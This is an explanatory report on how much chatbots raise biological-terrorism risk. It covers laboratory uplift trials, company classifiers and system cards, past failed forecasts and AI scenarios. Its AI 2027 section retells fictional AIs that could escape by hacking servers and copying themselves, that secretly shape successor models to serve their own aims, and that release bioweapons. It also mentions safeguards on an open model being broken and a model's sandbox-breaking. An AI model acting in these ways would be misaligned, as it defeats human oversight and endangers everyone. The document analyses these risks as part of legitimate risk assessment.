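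Poor hands-on skill may have been a smaller obstacle than the original analysis suggested. That analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, of whom only 12 completed the task, a success rate of 21%. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people ended up with materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%.

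People could choose the materials entirely at a computer, so a better chatbot should help at this stage. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect future trials to show more uplift, which is plausible but untested. The 29 people who chose correctly may also have been the most capable, in which case correct advice would help the others less than the 41% suggests.

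### Why companies added safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against biological misuse than its earlier models had. OpenAI did the same in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. Both companies said they could no longer rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon. The 2026 International AI Safety Report gives the same reason for the extra safeguards that several developers adopted in 2025. Neither company said it had shown that its model would enable a novice to make such a weapon.

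The difference matters because even quite weak evidence can keep a company from ruling something out. In Anthropic's planning trial, people with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet, but each group had only around ten people. That result is a good reason for caution when the possible harm is an epidemic, but it doesn't prove that novices would succeed in a laboratory, and the larger trial a few months later did not find that they would.

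The main new safeguard is a *classifier*, a separate AI system that checks requests and answers, and blocks any that look dangerous. Classifiers also block a lot of legitimate research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic made its Claude Fable 5 model block about 85% fewer biology requests. The model continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

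Anthropic's November model, Fable 5.2, blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than the previous version, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). When Fable blocks a request, a weaker model answers instead. Organisations that do beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser restrictions. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

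It isn't clear how much such safeguards slow down a determined user. Zhang and colleagues report that about 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. But some may have had difficulty without mentioning it, and their tasks were test problems, many of which a model had little reason to refuse. Such safeguards also don't restrict open-weight models, which users can run without a classifier.

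### What the latest system cards conclude

A *system card* is a developer's report on the tests it ran before releasing a model. Anthropic's recent system cards are more definite than its 2025 statements. In the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judges that the model "could meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new weapon.

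Anthropic reached the same conclusion about new weapons when it released Mythos 5.2 in November. Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise in which teams of experts used the model on difficult research problems. Graders thought the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model. But no report scored above three out of ten for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have changed it.

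These conclusions rest on the company's judgement of many different tests, and outsiders have no laboratory trial of a 2026 model to check them against. Reflection, another AI developer, has laboratory trials under way that may provide one. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial with novices.

### What experts still dispute

Some experts who test chatbots for AI companies are alarmed by the answers they get. In SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, recalls that one chatbot explained how to make a pathogen resist treatment and pointed out a weakness in a transit system. He said it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers contain public information and do not enable real-world harm.

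The companies' reply is only partly convincing. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, argues in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that getting all the information in one answer is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. Novices' higher scores with AI support his argument. But Relman is an expert who can tell a good answer from a bad one, so his experience is weaker evidence of what a novice could do with the same answer.

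In September 2026, Drew Endy judged that chatbots had so far had a relatively limited effect on biological risk, which fits the laboratory evidence. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, accepts that AI speeds up research and planning, but argues that most of the difficult steps are physical and that an attacker has to complete all of them. Both views could be correct now but no longer hold for the next models.

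AI models change faster than researchers can run and publish trials. RAND's January 2024 result was about chatbots from the previous summer. The laboratory trial finished in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. A finding that AI doesn't help can therefore be out of date by the time it is published. A finding that AI does help would stay valid longer, because new models seldom have less knowledge than old ones, although better safeguards could reduce what users get from them.

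The trials may also be testing the wrong people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. In Anthropic's tests of an earlier 2026 model, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a virology planning task with AI and 0.37 without it. No published trial has measured how much AI helps trained people in a laboratory. They are much rarer than novices but start much closer to being able to make a weapon.

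### Chatbots and biological design models

A chatbot such as ChatGPT learns mainly from text and can explain a method or suggest why an experiment failed. A *biological design model* learns from large collections of genetic sequences or protein structures and produces new ones. Researchers used such models to create the new viruses announced in August 2026.

Design models mainly help experts. A user has to know what to ask for, choose among many candidates and test them in a laboratory, where most may fail. An unskilled attacker would have little reason to design a new pathogen when known ones are dangerous enough. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), a US policy organisation, reports a similar distinction from a meeting of specialists, where some stressed that chatbots make knowledge available to more people, including malicious ones, and others stressed that design models may make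 sophisticated attackers more capable.

AI agents are making this distinction less clear. In 2023 GPT-4 could give a person step-by-step instructions for using protein design software. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, agents can increasingly run some of that software themselves, so people who could not operate it may be able to get results from it. Experts can also use agents to try many more designs. A novice with a new design would still have to make it in a laboratory, and most participants in the 2025 trial failed to produce even a harmless virus.

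## How have past predictions of mass-casualty terrorism turned out?

Most warnings about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction are too vague to check, because an attack that is "only a matter of time" can always come later. But three predictions from the 2000s had deadlines. They came from a US senator's survey of experts, a US commission, and a scientist who bet money on a disaster. No terrorist attack on the predicted scale happened before the deadlines, although COVID-19 made the bet hard to settle.

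### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent questionnaires to 132 specialists in security and the spread of weapons. He got 85 back, including some from former defence secretaries, weapons inspectors and scholars, and published the results in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005). The table gives their estimates for the following ten years.

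| Event | Median estimate | Average estimate | Did it happen by 2015? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear explosion in an attack by anyone, anywhere in the world | 20% | 29.2% | No |
| A major biological terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 20% | 32.6% | No |
| A major chemical terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 15% | 30.5% | No, unless the chlorine bombs in Iraq count |
| A terrorist "dirty bomb" that affects a major portion of a city | 40% | 39.8% | No |

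Lugar never defined "numerous", which matters most for the chemical question. Al-Qaeda in Iraq's chlorine bombs killed dozens of people, but apparently through the blast rather than the chlorine. The deadliest chemical attack of those years killed hundreds near Damascus in 2013. Western governments and many independent experts blamed the Syrian state.

Lugar asked about four risks separately, and the survey's best-known figure is his own estimate of the combined risk. He wrote that the answers suggested a combined risk of "as high as 50%" over five years and "as much as 70%" over ten. Combining the medians as if the four risks were independent gives 48% and 67%, close to his figures. He acknowledged that the risks were not independent, and if they tend to rise and fall together, the true combined risk is lower. Later writers dropped this caution. Righetti writes that experts in the survey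 estimated a 50% likelihood. A review of how people had cited the survey, by the American research laboratory Johns Hopkins APL (2024), quotes a work that presented the estimates as the risk of an attack on the United States, although Lugar had asked about the whole world.

The median respondent gave a biological attack a 10% chance within five years, which means a 90% chance of no attack. A writer at Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on weapons policy, was therefore mistaken to argue in December 2009 that the five-year estimates could be valid only if 2010 was a terrible year.

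Lugar also asked the same experts how many more countries would get nuclear weapons, which is a better test of their predictions because it asked for a number of events rather than the chance of one. For the next ten years, 60 of the 77 who answered said between two and five, and for the next 20 years the median answer was six. Only North Korea, which first tested a bomb in 2006, has acquired them since the survey. The experts were much too pessimistic about states, which is some reason to suspect they were too pessimistic about terrorists as well.

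### *World at Risk*

In 2008 a bipartisan commission set up by the US Congress predicted in *World at Risk* that terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless "the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". The commission thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one.

No such biological or nuclear attack took place. But the prediction set no minimum number of victims, so a small incident could have fulfilled it. In April 2013 a man in Mississippi posted letters containing crude ricin to President Obama and two other people, apparently to frame a rival. Nobody was hurt, and a private feud is hardly terrorism, but the same letters sent for a political motive might have made the prediction correct. The Islamic State's mustard gas would arguably have counted too if it had been used two years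 earlier. Neither was the kind of event the commission wanted governments to prepare for.

The commissioners made no attempt in more than 100 pages to justify "more likely than not" beyond saying that they had talked to many experts, according to *Predicting Alarmism*, a critical article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. One commissioner, Henry Sokolski, also criticised the prediction, the Arms Control Association reported at the time. In January 2010 the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) nevertheless called its assessment unanimous. The association's account quotes the prediction without the condition about decisive action, which makes it sound more certain than it was.

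### The Rees–Pinker bet

In 2002, Martin Rees predicted on the Long Bets website that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The casualties had to occur within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Casualties included people who needed hospital treatment as well as those who died, according to the terms quoted by the American writer Bob Ostertag on his blog.

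Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who has written two books on the decline of violence and other ills, accepted Rees's bet in 2017 for $400, with the winnings going to charity. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), a joint article for the New Statesman, sets out both men's reasoning. Pinker thought any extreme and specific kind of event that had never happened before was unlikely. He argued that few people want senseless destruction, and only a fraction of those have the skill and discipline to engineer a disease. He also suspected that audiences reward pessimists for seeming serious. Rees, who hoped to lose the bet, answered that a single successful attack would be too many if the damage spread around the world, and that years of steady progress can end in one sudden loss.

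Then COVID-19 killed far more than a million people. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so Pinker would win if the virus had spread naturally from animals to people, and Rees would win if it had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, but both men thought the evidence too weak and agreed to wait.

Pinker (2024) explained in *Betting men* that he and Rees later borrowed a rule and a deadline for their bet from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of 11 listed public health agencies had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Matt Ridley, a science writer who knows both men and favours the leak theory, checked the list that December and found no agency that had said so or seemed about to. Pinker was therefore set to win under the rule, although he told Ridley that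 he put the chance of a leak at 60% and so thought he had probably lost on the facts.

Opinion is still divided on the origin of Covid-19. In August 2026 Ashish Jha, who had coordinated the White House's response to the pandemic, said he now considered a leak the most likely explanation (Turley 2026, *This is Going to Surprise Some People*). The same month Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* reported that superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, still favoured a natural origin in a new poll. The blog's author had just won $250,000 by betting on that result.

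A laboratory leak would make Rees right about error but not about terrorism, since nobody seriously involved in the dispute over the bet suggests that terrorists released the virus. He had grouped the two because he thought the spread of skills would cause both. But the Wuhan laboratory was a state institute with trained staff, so an accident there would be little evidence of what a lone attacker can do.

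### What a quiet decade proves

Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a major attack at 2% and another puts it at 20%. The chance of ten quiet years in a row is 82% (0.98¹⁰) under the first estimate and 11% (0.8¹⁰) under the second. A quiet decade is thus nearly eight times as likely under the lower estimate. If those are the only options, someone who began by thinking the two equally credible should end up about 88% confident in the lower one.

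The same decade is very weak evidence for choosing between estimates that are already low. Ten quiet years are 98% likely if the yearly chance is 0.2%, and 82% likely if it is 2%. Someone who initially considered those two estimates equally likely would end up only about 55% confident in the lower one.

Four of Lugar's respondents put the chance of a major biological attack within ten years at 97% or more, which left at most a 3% chance of a decade without one. The median respondent put the chance of an attack at 20%, leaving an 80% chance of no attack. No major biological attack occurred in that decade, which is strong evidence against the four highest forecasts and almost none against the median.

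The commission's prediction is harder to judge because "more likely than not" can mean anything from 51% to near certainty. Five years without an attack had a 49% chance if the commission meant 51%, but only a 5% chance if it meant 95%. The lack of an attack therefore discredits the confident reading, which many people must have taken, but not the cautious one.

The three failed predictions are weaker evidence than three independent failures would be, because they covered many of the same years. If 2010 passed without the kind of attack they predicted, that can count only once. The forecasters also overlapped. Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of nuclear terrorism, answered Lugar's survey and then served on the commission.

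### Did the warnings prevent the attacks?

A commissioner could reply that the world heeded the commission's warning. In the Belfer Center's *Testimony to the House Armed Services Committee*, the witness presented the commission's findings and asked whether such attacks were inevitable and whether there was an alternative to fatalism. A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster will look like a false alarm afterwards, but there are at least some ways to tell the two apart.

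One way to test whether a warning helped prevent an attack is to check whether anyone did what it asked. The commission's January 2010 report card gave the US government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack, a danger the commissioners had ranked above nuclear terrorism. If that grade was right, decisive action is a poor explanation for the lack of mass-casualty attacks in the years that followed, at least for biological ones.

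Prevention is a more plausible explanation for the absence of nuclear attacks. By 2005, the United States had helped to destroy 6,624 former Soviet warheads under a programme that Lugar founded with Senator Sam Nunn in 1991, leaving fewer to steal. But Lugar's respondents, who included Nunn, knew about the programme, and their estimates already allowed for it. Prevention could therefore explain the absence of attacks only if it went beyond what they expected.

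If the police and intelligence services had prevented several major attacks, some of their arrests should have exposed groups that were close to having a working weapon. But the plots that reached the courts have mostly been crude, like the ones involving ricin. This is only moderate evidence that there was little to prevent, because governments may have kept more serious cases secret, and attacks that were deterred would not have led to arrests.

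A forecaster can make the question much easier to answer by giving two estimates in advance, one for a world that takes the precautions and one for a world that doesn't. Neither Lugar nor the commission did this, but some more recent forecasters have.

### Forecasts for 2028

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the effect of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, on biological risk. The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. That category is broader than terrorism, since a state or a careless laboratory could also cause such an epidemic.

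The median expert put the chance at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of laboratory problem-solving on which models have since beaten most experts. In a separate scenario, where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if companies also kept their best models closed and hardened them against misuse, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen both customers and orders.

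The experts gave a slightly lower risk for an AI system that lets half of all untrained people make a live virus than for one that does well on a written test, although the first would be far more alarming. The difference may be noise in a small sample, but it suggests that the figures should be read as rough estimates that the risk would be "a few times higher", rather than as measurements. The sample was also far from random. The institute invited about 1,500 experts, and the few who finished had been told to expect 5 to 15 hours of work, so they may have cared about the subject more than most of their colleagues.

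The participants badly underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Most thought that models would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so in April 2025. Taken literally, the condition for the 1.5% forecast had been met before the study came out.

A later survey suggests that forecasters did not then raise their estimates fivefold. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe how the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists nearly the same question, months after o3's result. The median was again 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The respondents were different people, so the comparison is loose. But either the test score was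 a poor measure of real danger, or people overestimate how much news will change their minds.

This group had also predicted the results of the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, and they erred in the opposite direction, expecting AI to help far more than it did. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate. Their median forecast was that 40% of the novices with AI would finish the core tasks, compared with 16% for the superforecasters and an actual result of about 5%. When 65 of the participants answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, nine raised it and 30 did not change it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median would rise to 0.7% if a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

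Forecasters have expected AI to achieve high test scores later than it did, while overestimating how soon those scores would lead to practical help. Moving every estimate in the same direction wouldn't correct both errors. The participants also disagreed far more than the median shows. In the first round, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

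### Why detailed stories seem likely

Part of the difficulty is that people judge the chance of an event by how easily they can picture it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 how this leads to what they called the *conjunction fallacy*, the mistake of thinking that two things together are more likely than one of them alone. They had asked some professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations that year. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high.

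That can't be right, because relations break down in every case in which both things happen. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the story easier to believe but less likely to come true. The same applies to terrorism. "A cult led by a disgraced virologist will release an altered influenza virus at an airport next summer" sounds more plausible than "a cult will cause an epidemic", but it is only one of the many ways in which the vague prediction could come true. If it adds four details, each with a 50% chance given the ones before it, it is a sixteenth as likely as the vague one.

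Detailed scenarios can help in estimating the damage from an attack. Carpenter and colleagues cite an exercise in which the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday. The chance of exactly that attack is practically zero, but an insurer can count the buildings and workers near a street corner, which it can't do for "an attack on a city". Carpenter and colleagues want some people to write such scenarios and others, working independently, to estimate their probabilities, so that a gripping story doesn't seem more likely than it is.

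They are just as worried about the opposite mistake, which they call the Lucretius problem: people infer future risks only from what has already happened. Estimates based only on past attacks leave out kinds of attack that nobody has tried, and they can mislead about dangers that are well known but rare. For example, a disaster that had a 1% chance of happening each year and would kill ten million people would kill an average of 100,000 people a year, far more than terrorists do now. Yet a 20-year record would have an 82% chance of containing no such disaster, and an analyst who relied on that record would put the average at zero.

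This problem is severe for the 2028 forecasts. Ten quiet years make a yearly risk of 20% look much less credible than one of 2%. It would take about 170 quiet years to distinguish the experts' 1.5% from their 0.3% equally well, and by then the technology would have changed so much that the early years would be evidence about a different risk.

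## What part do terrorists play in AI scenarios and warnings since 2025?

Terrorists appear in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario of recent years, but they never carry out an attack. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems take over its research and soon become far more capable than people. In October 2027 a committee has to decide whether to keep using a system that seems to be working against the company, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it, and in 2030 an AI system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts the system down and builds safer ones, and a small group of people stays in control.

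### From the terrorist to the machine

The table lists the main passages that involve terrorists, other malicious users or biological weapons.

| Date in the story | What happens | Who might do the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-1, an unreleased model, could give terrorists substantial help in designing biological weapons. OpenBrain assures the government that it will refuse. | Terrorists |
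| July 2027 | OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini. Outside testers retrain it on public weapons data and find it alarmingly good at instructing amateurs. Officials fear that terrorists who got hold of its parameters could destroy civilisation. | Terrorists |
| October 2027 | A newspaper reports that a secret OpenBrain system is out of control and mentions its extreme ability with biological weapons. | Terrorists or the AI |
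| December 2027 (race) | People remember the warnings about AI-enabled biological weapons as scaremongering, because no attack came. | Nobody |
| 2028 (race) | OpenBrain releases Agent-5 after showing that it would always refuse malicious requests. | Nobody, as far as the public knows |
| Mid-2030 (race) | Consensus-1, an AI system that American and Chinese AIs designed together, releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. | The AI |
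| February 2028 (slowdown) | Researchers ask Safer-3 for the most dangerous thing it could do. It offers plans for an organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. | The AI, or whoever controls it |

The terrorists in the story have no names, causes or plans. In the first half of 2027, the danger shifts from the people using the AI to the AI itself. In January, OpenBrain's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to survive on its own by breaking into servers and copying itself. In April, the company plans to keep its next model, Agent-3, for internal use, so the team puts less effort into the usual defences against misuse and more into making sure the model doesn't develop aims of its own. This makes sense because terrorists can't reach the model to misuse it, while OpenBrain's own staff depend on it more every month.

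In the story, many people fear in late 2026 that AI will take their jobs, and 10,000 of them protest in Washington. A year later, the government tightens its control over OpenBrain because of concerns about misalignment, the power of a private company and job losses. Terrorism isn't among its reasons, although three months earlier officials had thought that terrorists with the right computer file might end civilisation.

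Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists but struggled to grow bacteria in secret. By contrast, the AI Consensus-1 directs millions of robots and a worldwide network of factories by 2030, so it does not lack equipment or practical skill. The evidence that most novices fail at laboratory work is therefore little comfort in this scenario, unless the same difficulties would also slow the AI's rise to power.

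### Two meanings of "aligned"

In late 2025 OpenBrain tells the government that it has "aligned" Agent-1, meaning that the model will refuse malicious requests. Testers can check this claim, at least roughly, by making many such requests.

By September 2027 in the scenario AI 2027, "aligned" refers to what a model is trying to achieve. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and only occasionally rewarded honesty. It pursues success and faster AI progress, and treats its makers' other rules much as a company director might treat tiresome regulations. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that this comparison risks making the model sound too human. Behavioural tests can't easily settle whether a model is aligned in this sense, because a model that shares its makers' aims may give the same answers as one that only wants to appear to share them.

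A model can be aligned in the sense that it refuses malicious requests without being aligned in its own goals. Before OpenBrain releases Agent-5, it presents a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe, to show that the model would refuse every malicious request. A note in the scenario confirms that it would, so terrorists get no help from Agent-5. But Agent-4 has secretly designed Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. Consensus-1 inherits the same distorted aims, and humanity dies.

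The slowdown ending also raises the question of whose aims an AI should share. A few of the executives and officials in charge of OpenBrain's systems fantasise about taking over the world, which they could do by secretly instructing the AIs to be loyal to them. An AI that obeyed them faithfully would be aligned with them but disastrous for everyone else. This would be misuse by members of the committee that is supposed to prevent it.

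### Why does no attack happen?

*AI 2027* barely explains why no terrorist attack happens. In early 2026, an open-weight model matches Agent-0, OpenBrain's latest public model a few months earlier. If open-weight models stayed about a year behind, one as capable as Agent-3-mini would be on the internet by the summer of 2028, and anyone could retrain it as the testers did. The AI systems advising the government by then might stop an attack, since a plague could interfere with their plans. But the main story doesn't cover this, so the lack of an attack looks more like a plot convenience than a forecast.

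The lack of terrorist attacks matters to the plot of AI 2027. In December 2027, a few people warn that Agent-5 is gathering power. Others dismiss the warning because earlier ones about biological weapons, disinformation and stock market crashes never came true. This is poor reasoning, because a lack of terrorist attacks is almost no evidence about what Agent-5 is trying to do. But it is quite believable, since the failed predictions of the 2000s have already made some people suspicious of any warning about mass-casualty terrorism.

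### Scenarios with more active attackers

Malicious users do much more damage in a scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. CFG's *The future of AI* contains five scenarios with two endings each. In the ending called "Decentralised mayhem", an American company releases an open-weight AI agent in late 2027, with protections meant to stop people from retraining it for harmful purposes. By December a research collective has broken the protections without making the model less capable. Uncensored copies spread, and criminal gangs and lone hackers use them against shops, delivery networks and local governments.

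Terrorism appears in this ending only as a figure of speech, when a newly elected American president calls AI crime "the new frontier of terrorism". Many of the attackers want ransom money. American authorities cause some of the worst damage themselves when they respond by shutting down thousands of hijacked servers, which leads to billions of dollars in losses.

In the other ending of the same scenario, an AI-designed biological weapon "never emerges". CFG gives two reasons: specialised biological models still can't simulate viral mutations accurately, and international rules have made the supply of biological materials more secure. The scenario assumes that AI progress stalls by late 2026, which has not happened, so weak models are now a poor reason for confidence, though secure supplies would help no matter how good the models became.

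Another scenario, published online in early 2025, is closer to the usual fear. In it, tests show by 2027 that the best models, including open ones, could meaningfully help someone engineer a pandemic. Governments do too little because there has been no major incident. Laboratory work is still difficult enough to give some protection, and by luck no sufficiently motivated terrorist has appeared. By 2030 people can find open models that will design unnaturally deadly pathogens on request, and there is no quick way to protect everyone else.

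Roger Brent, who later argued in the RAND paper he co-wrote that models could already guide a motivated user, thought this timetable was too slow. He replied in March 2025 that models were already giving biologists patient, detailed advice on laboratory work. He also doubted that developers could make a model useless for weapons, because its knowledge of dangerous microbes was too closely tied to the rest of its knowledge of biology. Models' scores on written tests have since supported his view of the quality of their advice, though the laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit to novices.

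Boaz Barak's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) treats terrorism as a smaller part of the problem. Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, sorts the ways AI could go very wrong into five overlapping families: misuse, loss of control, a takeover by a few people, a shift of power towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" in which many smaller failures add up. If AI does turn out badly, he expects the hot mess.

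Barak thinks hackers and biological attackers face different obstacles. He expects AI to help defenders more than hackers in the long run, because it makes faulty software cheap to fix and could give even a small charity a round-the-clock security team. Biological attackers need materials, a way to make and spread the weapon, and enough secrecy to avoid being stopped, as well as information. But he thinks a lack of information is a bigger obstacle for them than for people who want chemical or nuclear weapons, and he is less sure that defenders have the advantage. Since open models keep improving, he sees a chatbot's refusals as a way to "buy time" for early detection of outbreaks, faster vaccines, protective equipment and the screening of DNA orders.

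He also has a more general reason for optimism. If intelligence depends on computing power, and defenders have far more of it than attackers, then defenders should be able to predict attackers' moves and find responses the attackers never considered. This argument is more convincing for hacking than for disease, because the slow part of defending against disease is physical.

Barak also retells a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent writers on the danger of losing control of AI. In it, an AI system called Sable creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it more computing power. Barak finds this less realistic than the gradual chain of systems in *AI 2027*, a scenario he also considers unlikely but can't rule out. In both stories, an AI uses the kind of pathogen that people usually associate with terrorists.

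### Warnings to the public

In one of the boldest recent claims about terrorists, Bill Gates wrote in his annual letter of January 2026 that a non-governmental group using open-source AI tools to design a bioterrorism weapon was now an even greater risk than a natural pandemic. He gave no figures for the comparison. The letter was mostly optimistic, but news reports picked out the warning.

Respiratory pandemics that killed about a million people or more began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2019, a rough rate of nearly 4% a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% with more capable AI. Gates's ranking went well beyond what those experts believed, though he could still be right if an engineered disease would be many times deadlier than a natural one, or if the risk rises steeply in later years.

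Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, was more careful. In a speech in October 2025, he said that terrorists were already trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance of targets. The interviews with former members of Boko Haram have since supported this modest account. McCallum also raised the possible future danger of AI systems escaping human control, but stressed that he was not predicting anything out of a Hollywood film.

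In the spring of 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a box of test tubes to a private White House briefing on AI. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled correctly, and that a chatbot had provided the recipe. The box was a vivid warning to officials, but it was weak evidence of what a novice could do, because Casagrande was an expert. Props can also persuade people of things that aren't true. In 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, held up a small vial at the United Nations to illustrate the threat of Iraqi anthrax, and inspectors later found no stockpile.

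Officials can also be too dismissive. The Spectator's *Will any lone fanatic soon be capable of bioterrorism?* (2026), a review of Annie Jacobsen's book *Biological War*, begins with a Downing Street meeting on pandemic security that the reviewer had pressed for in the summer of 2020. The reviewer recalls scientists and security officials explaining that an engineered pathogen from a small group or one person was essentially science fiction. Six years later, according to the review, Jacobsen believes that such weapons still require more resources than an amateur has, but that the margin of safety is shrinking fast.

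### What are such stories good for?

Until recently, most detailed stories about engineered plagues came from novelists. *Lone wolf bioterrorists and the trajectory of apocalyptic narratives* (Levontin, Walton and colleagues, 2017) examined science fiction about lone attackers for lessons about real threats. Using fiction made sense because no terrorist had caused a large pandemic that researchers could study.

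Forecasters write scenarios for a similar reason. Kokotajlo and colleagues think that having to describe a whole future reveals questions that a general argument can miss, and that specific predictions let people check later who was right. They wrote their story one period at a time, repeatedly asking what would happen next, and threw away several complete drafts. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and took comments from more than 100 people.

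The scenario is a useful source of questions but weaker evidence about what will happen. When it came out, its writers thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to match people at most mental work, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They also have much less confidence in their account of events after 2026, which includes every biological attack in the story. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging, which may also make the story seem more likely than it is.

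Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to turn stories into estimates of risk. They divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has thought of yet. An agency writes a detailed story about a disaster that nobody had considered. Specialists from the insurance industry then estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The agency adds their answer to its running total, publishes the result and starts on another story. In its simplest form, the total is

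**expected yearly loss = the sum, over all scenarios, of events per year × average loss per event**

In *AI 2027*, officials fear in July 2027 that terrorists will obtain the model Agent-3-mini. Earlier in the scenario, China steals Agent-2, but only with help from inside OpenBrain, which Chinese spies have been infiltrating for years. Russia tries to steal the same model and fails. A terrorist group would presumably do worse than Russia, so it would probably have to wait for Agent-3-mini to be leaked or openly released.

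Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a group gets a copy and a 2% chance that the group then causes an epidemic that kills five million people. The expected loss is 1,000 deaths a year. An analyst who counted only a quarter of this risk would leave out 750 of those deaths.

All these numbers are invented, which is the method's main weakness. If the 2% were 20%, the estimate would be 10,000 deaths a year, and nobody has data that could firmly rule out either percentage.

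One extreme story can also outweigh all the others. If someone put the yearly chance that all eight billion people die at one in 10,000, the expected loss would be 800,000 deaths a year, 800 times as high as in the example above. Carpenter and colleagues worry that exaggerated estimates of this kind could lead a regulator to ban or delay AI without good reason. They propose keeping the specialists independent of the storytellers, but in their mathematical model they assume, without evidence, that the specialists' errors shrink as the imagined disaster grows. Real specialists might be as frightened as everyone else, or might dismiss anything that has never happened.

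### Failed attacks and defenders who adapt

Stories about terrorism usually assume that the attack succeeds. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the car-bomb exercise for insurers and their own example of an AI-assisted attack both do this, and they want some stories to include people who intervene. The writers would look for points where a different decision could have prevented the disaster, and the specialists would re-estimate the loss with that decision in place. In the Agent-3-mini example, OpenBrain might notice the theft, a supplier might report a strange order, or doctors might contain the outbreak early. If such measures together stopped three in four epidemics, expected deaths would fall from 1,000 a year to 250. Estimating the effect of each measure separately would also help a government decide which to fund.

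Even a story with good defenders may leave out incompetent attackers, such as Aum Shinrikyo's biologists. A realistic scenario about the next ten years would probably include several groups that buy the wrong equipment, quarrel or confide in a police informer. Such failures make dull reading, but police and governments would learn from them what to look for. The main story of *AI 2027* contains no failed attack that anyone could learn from.

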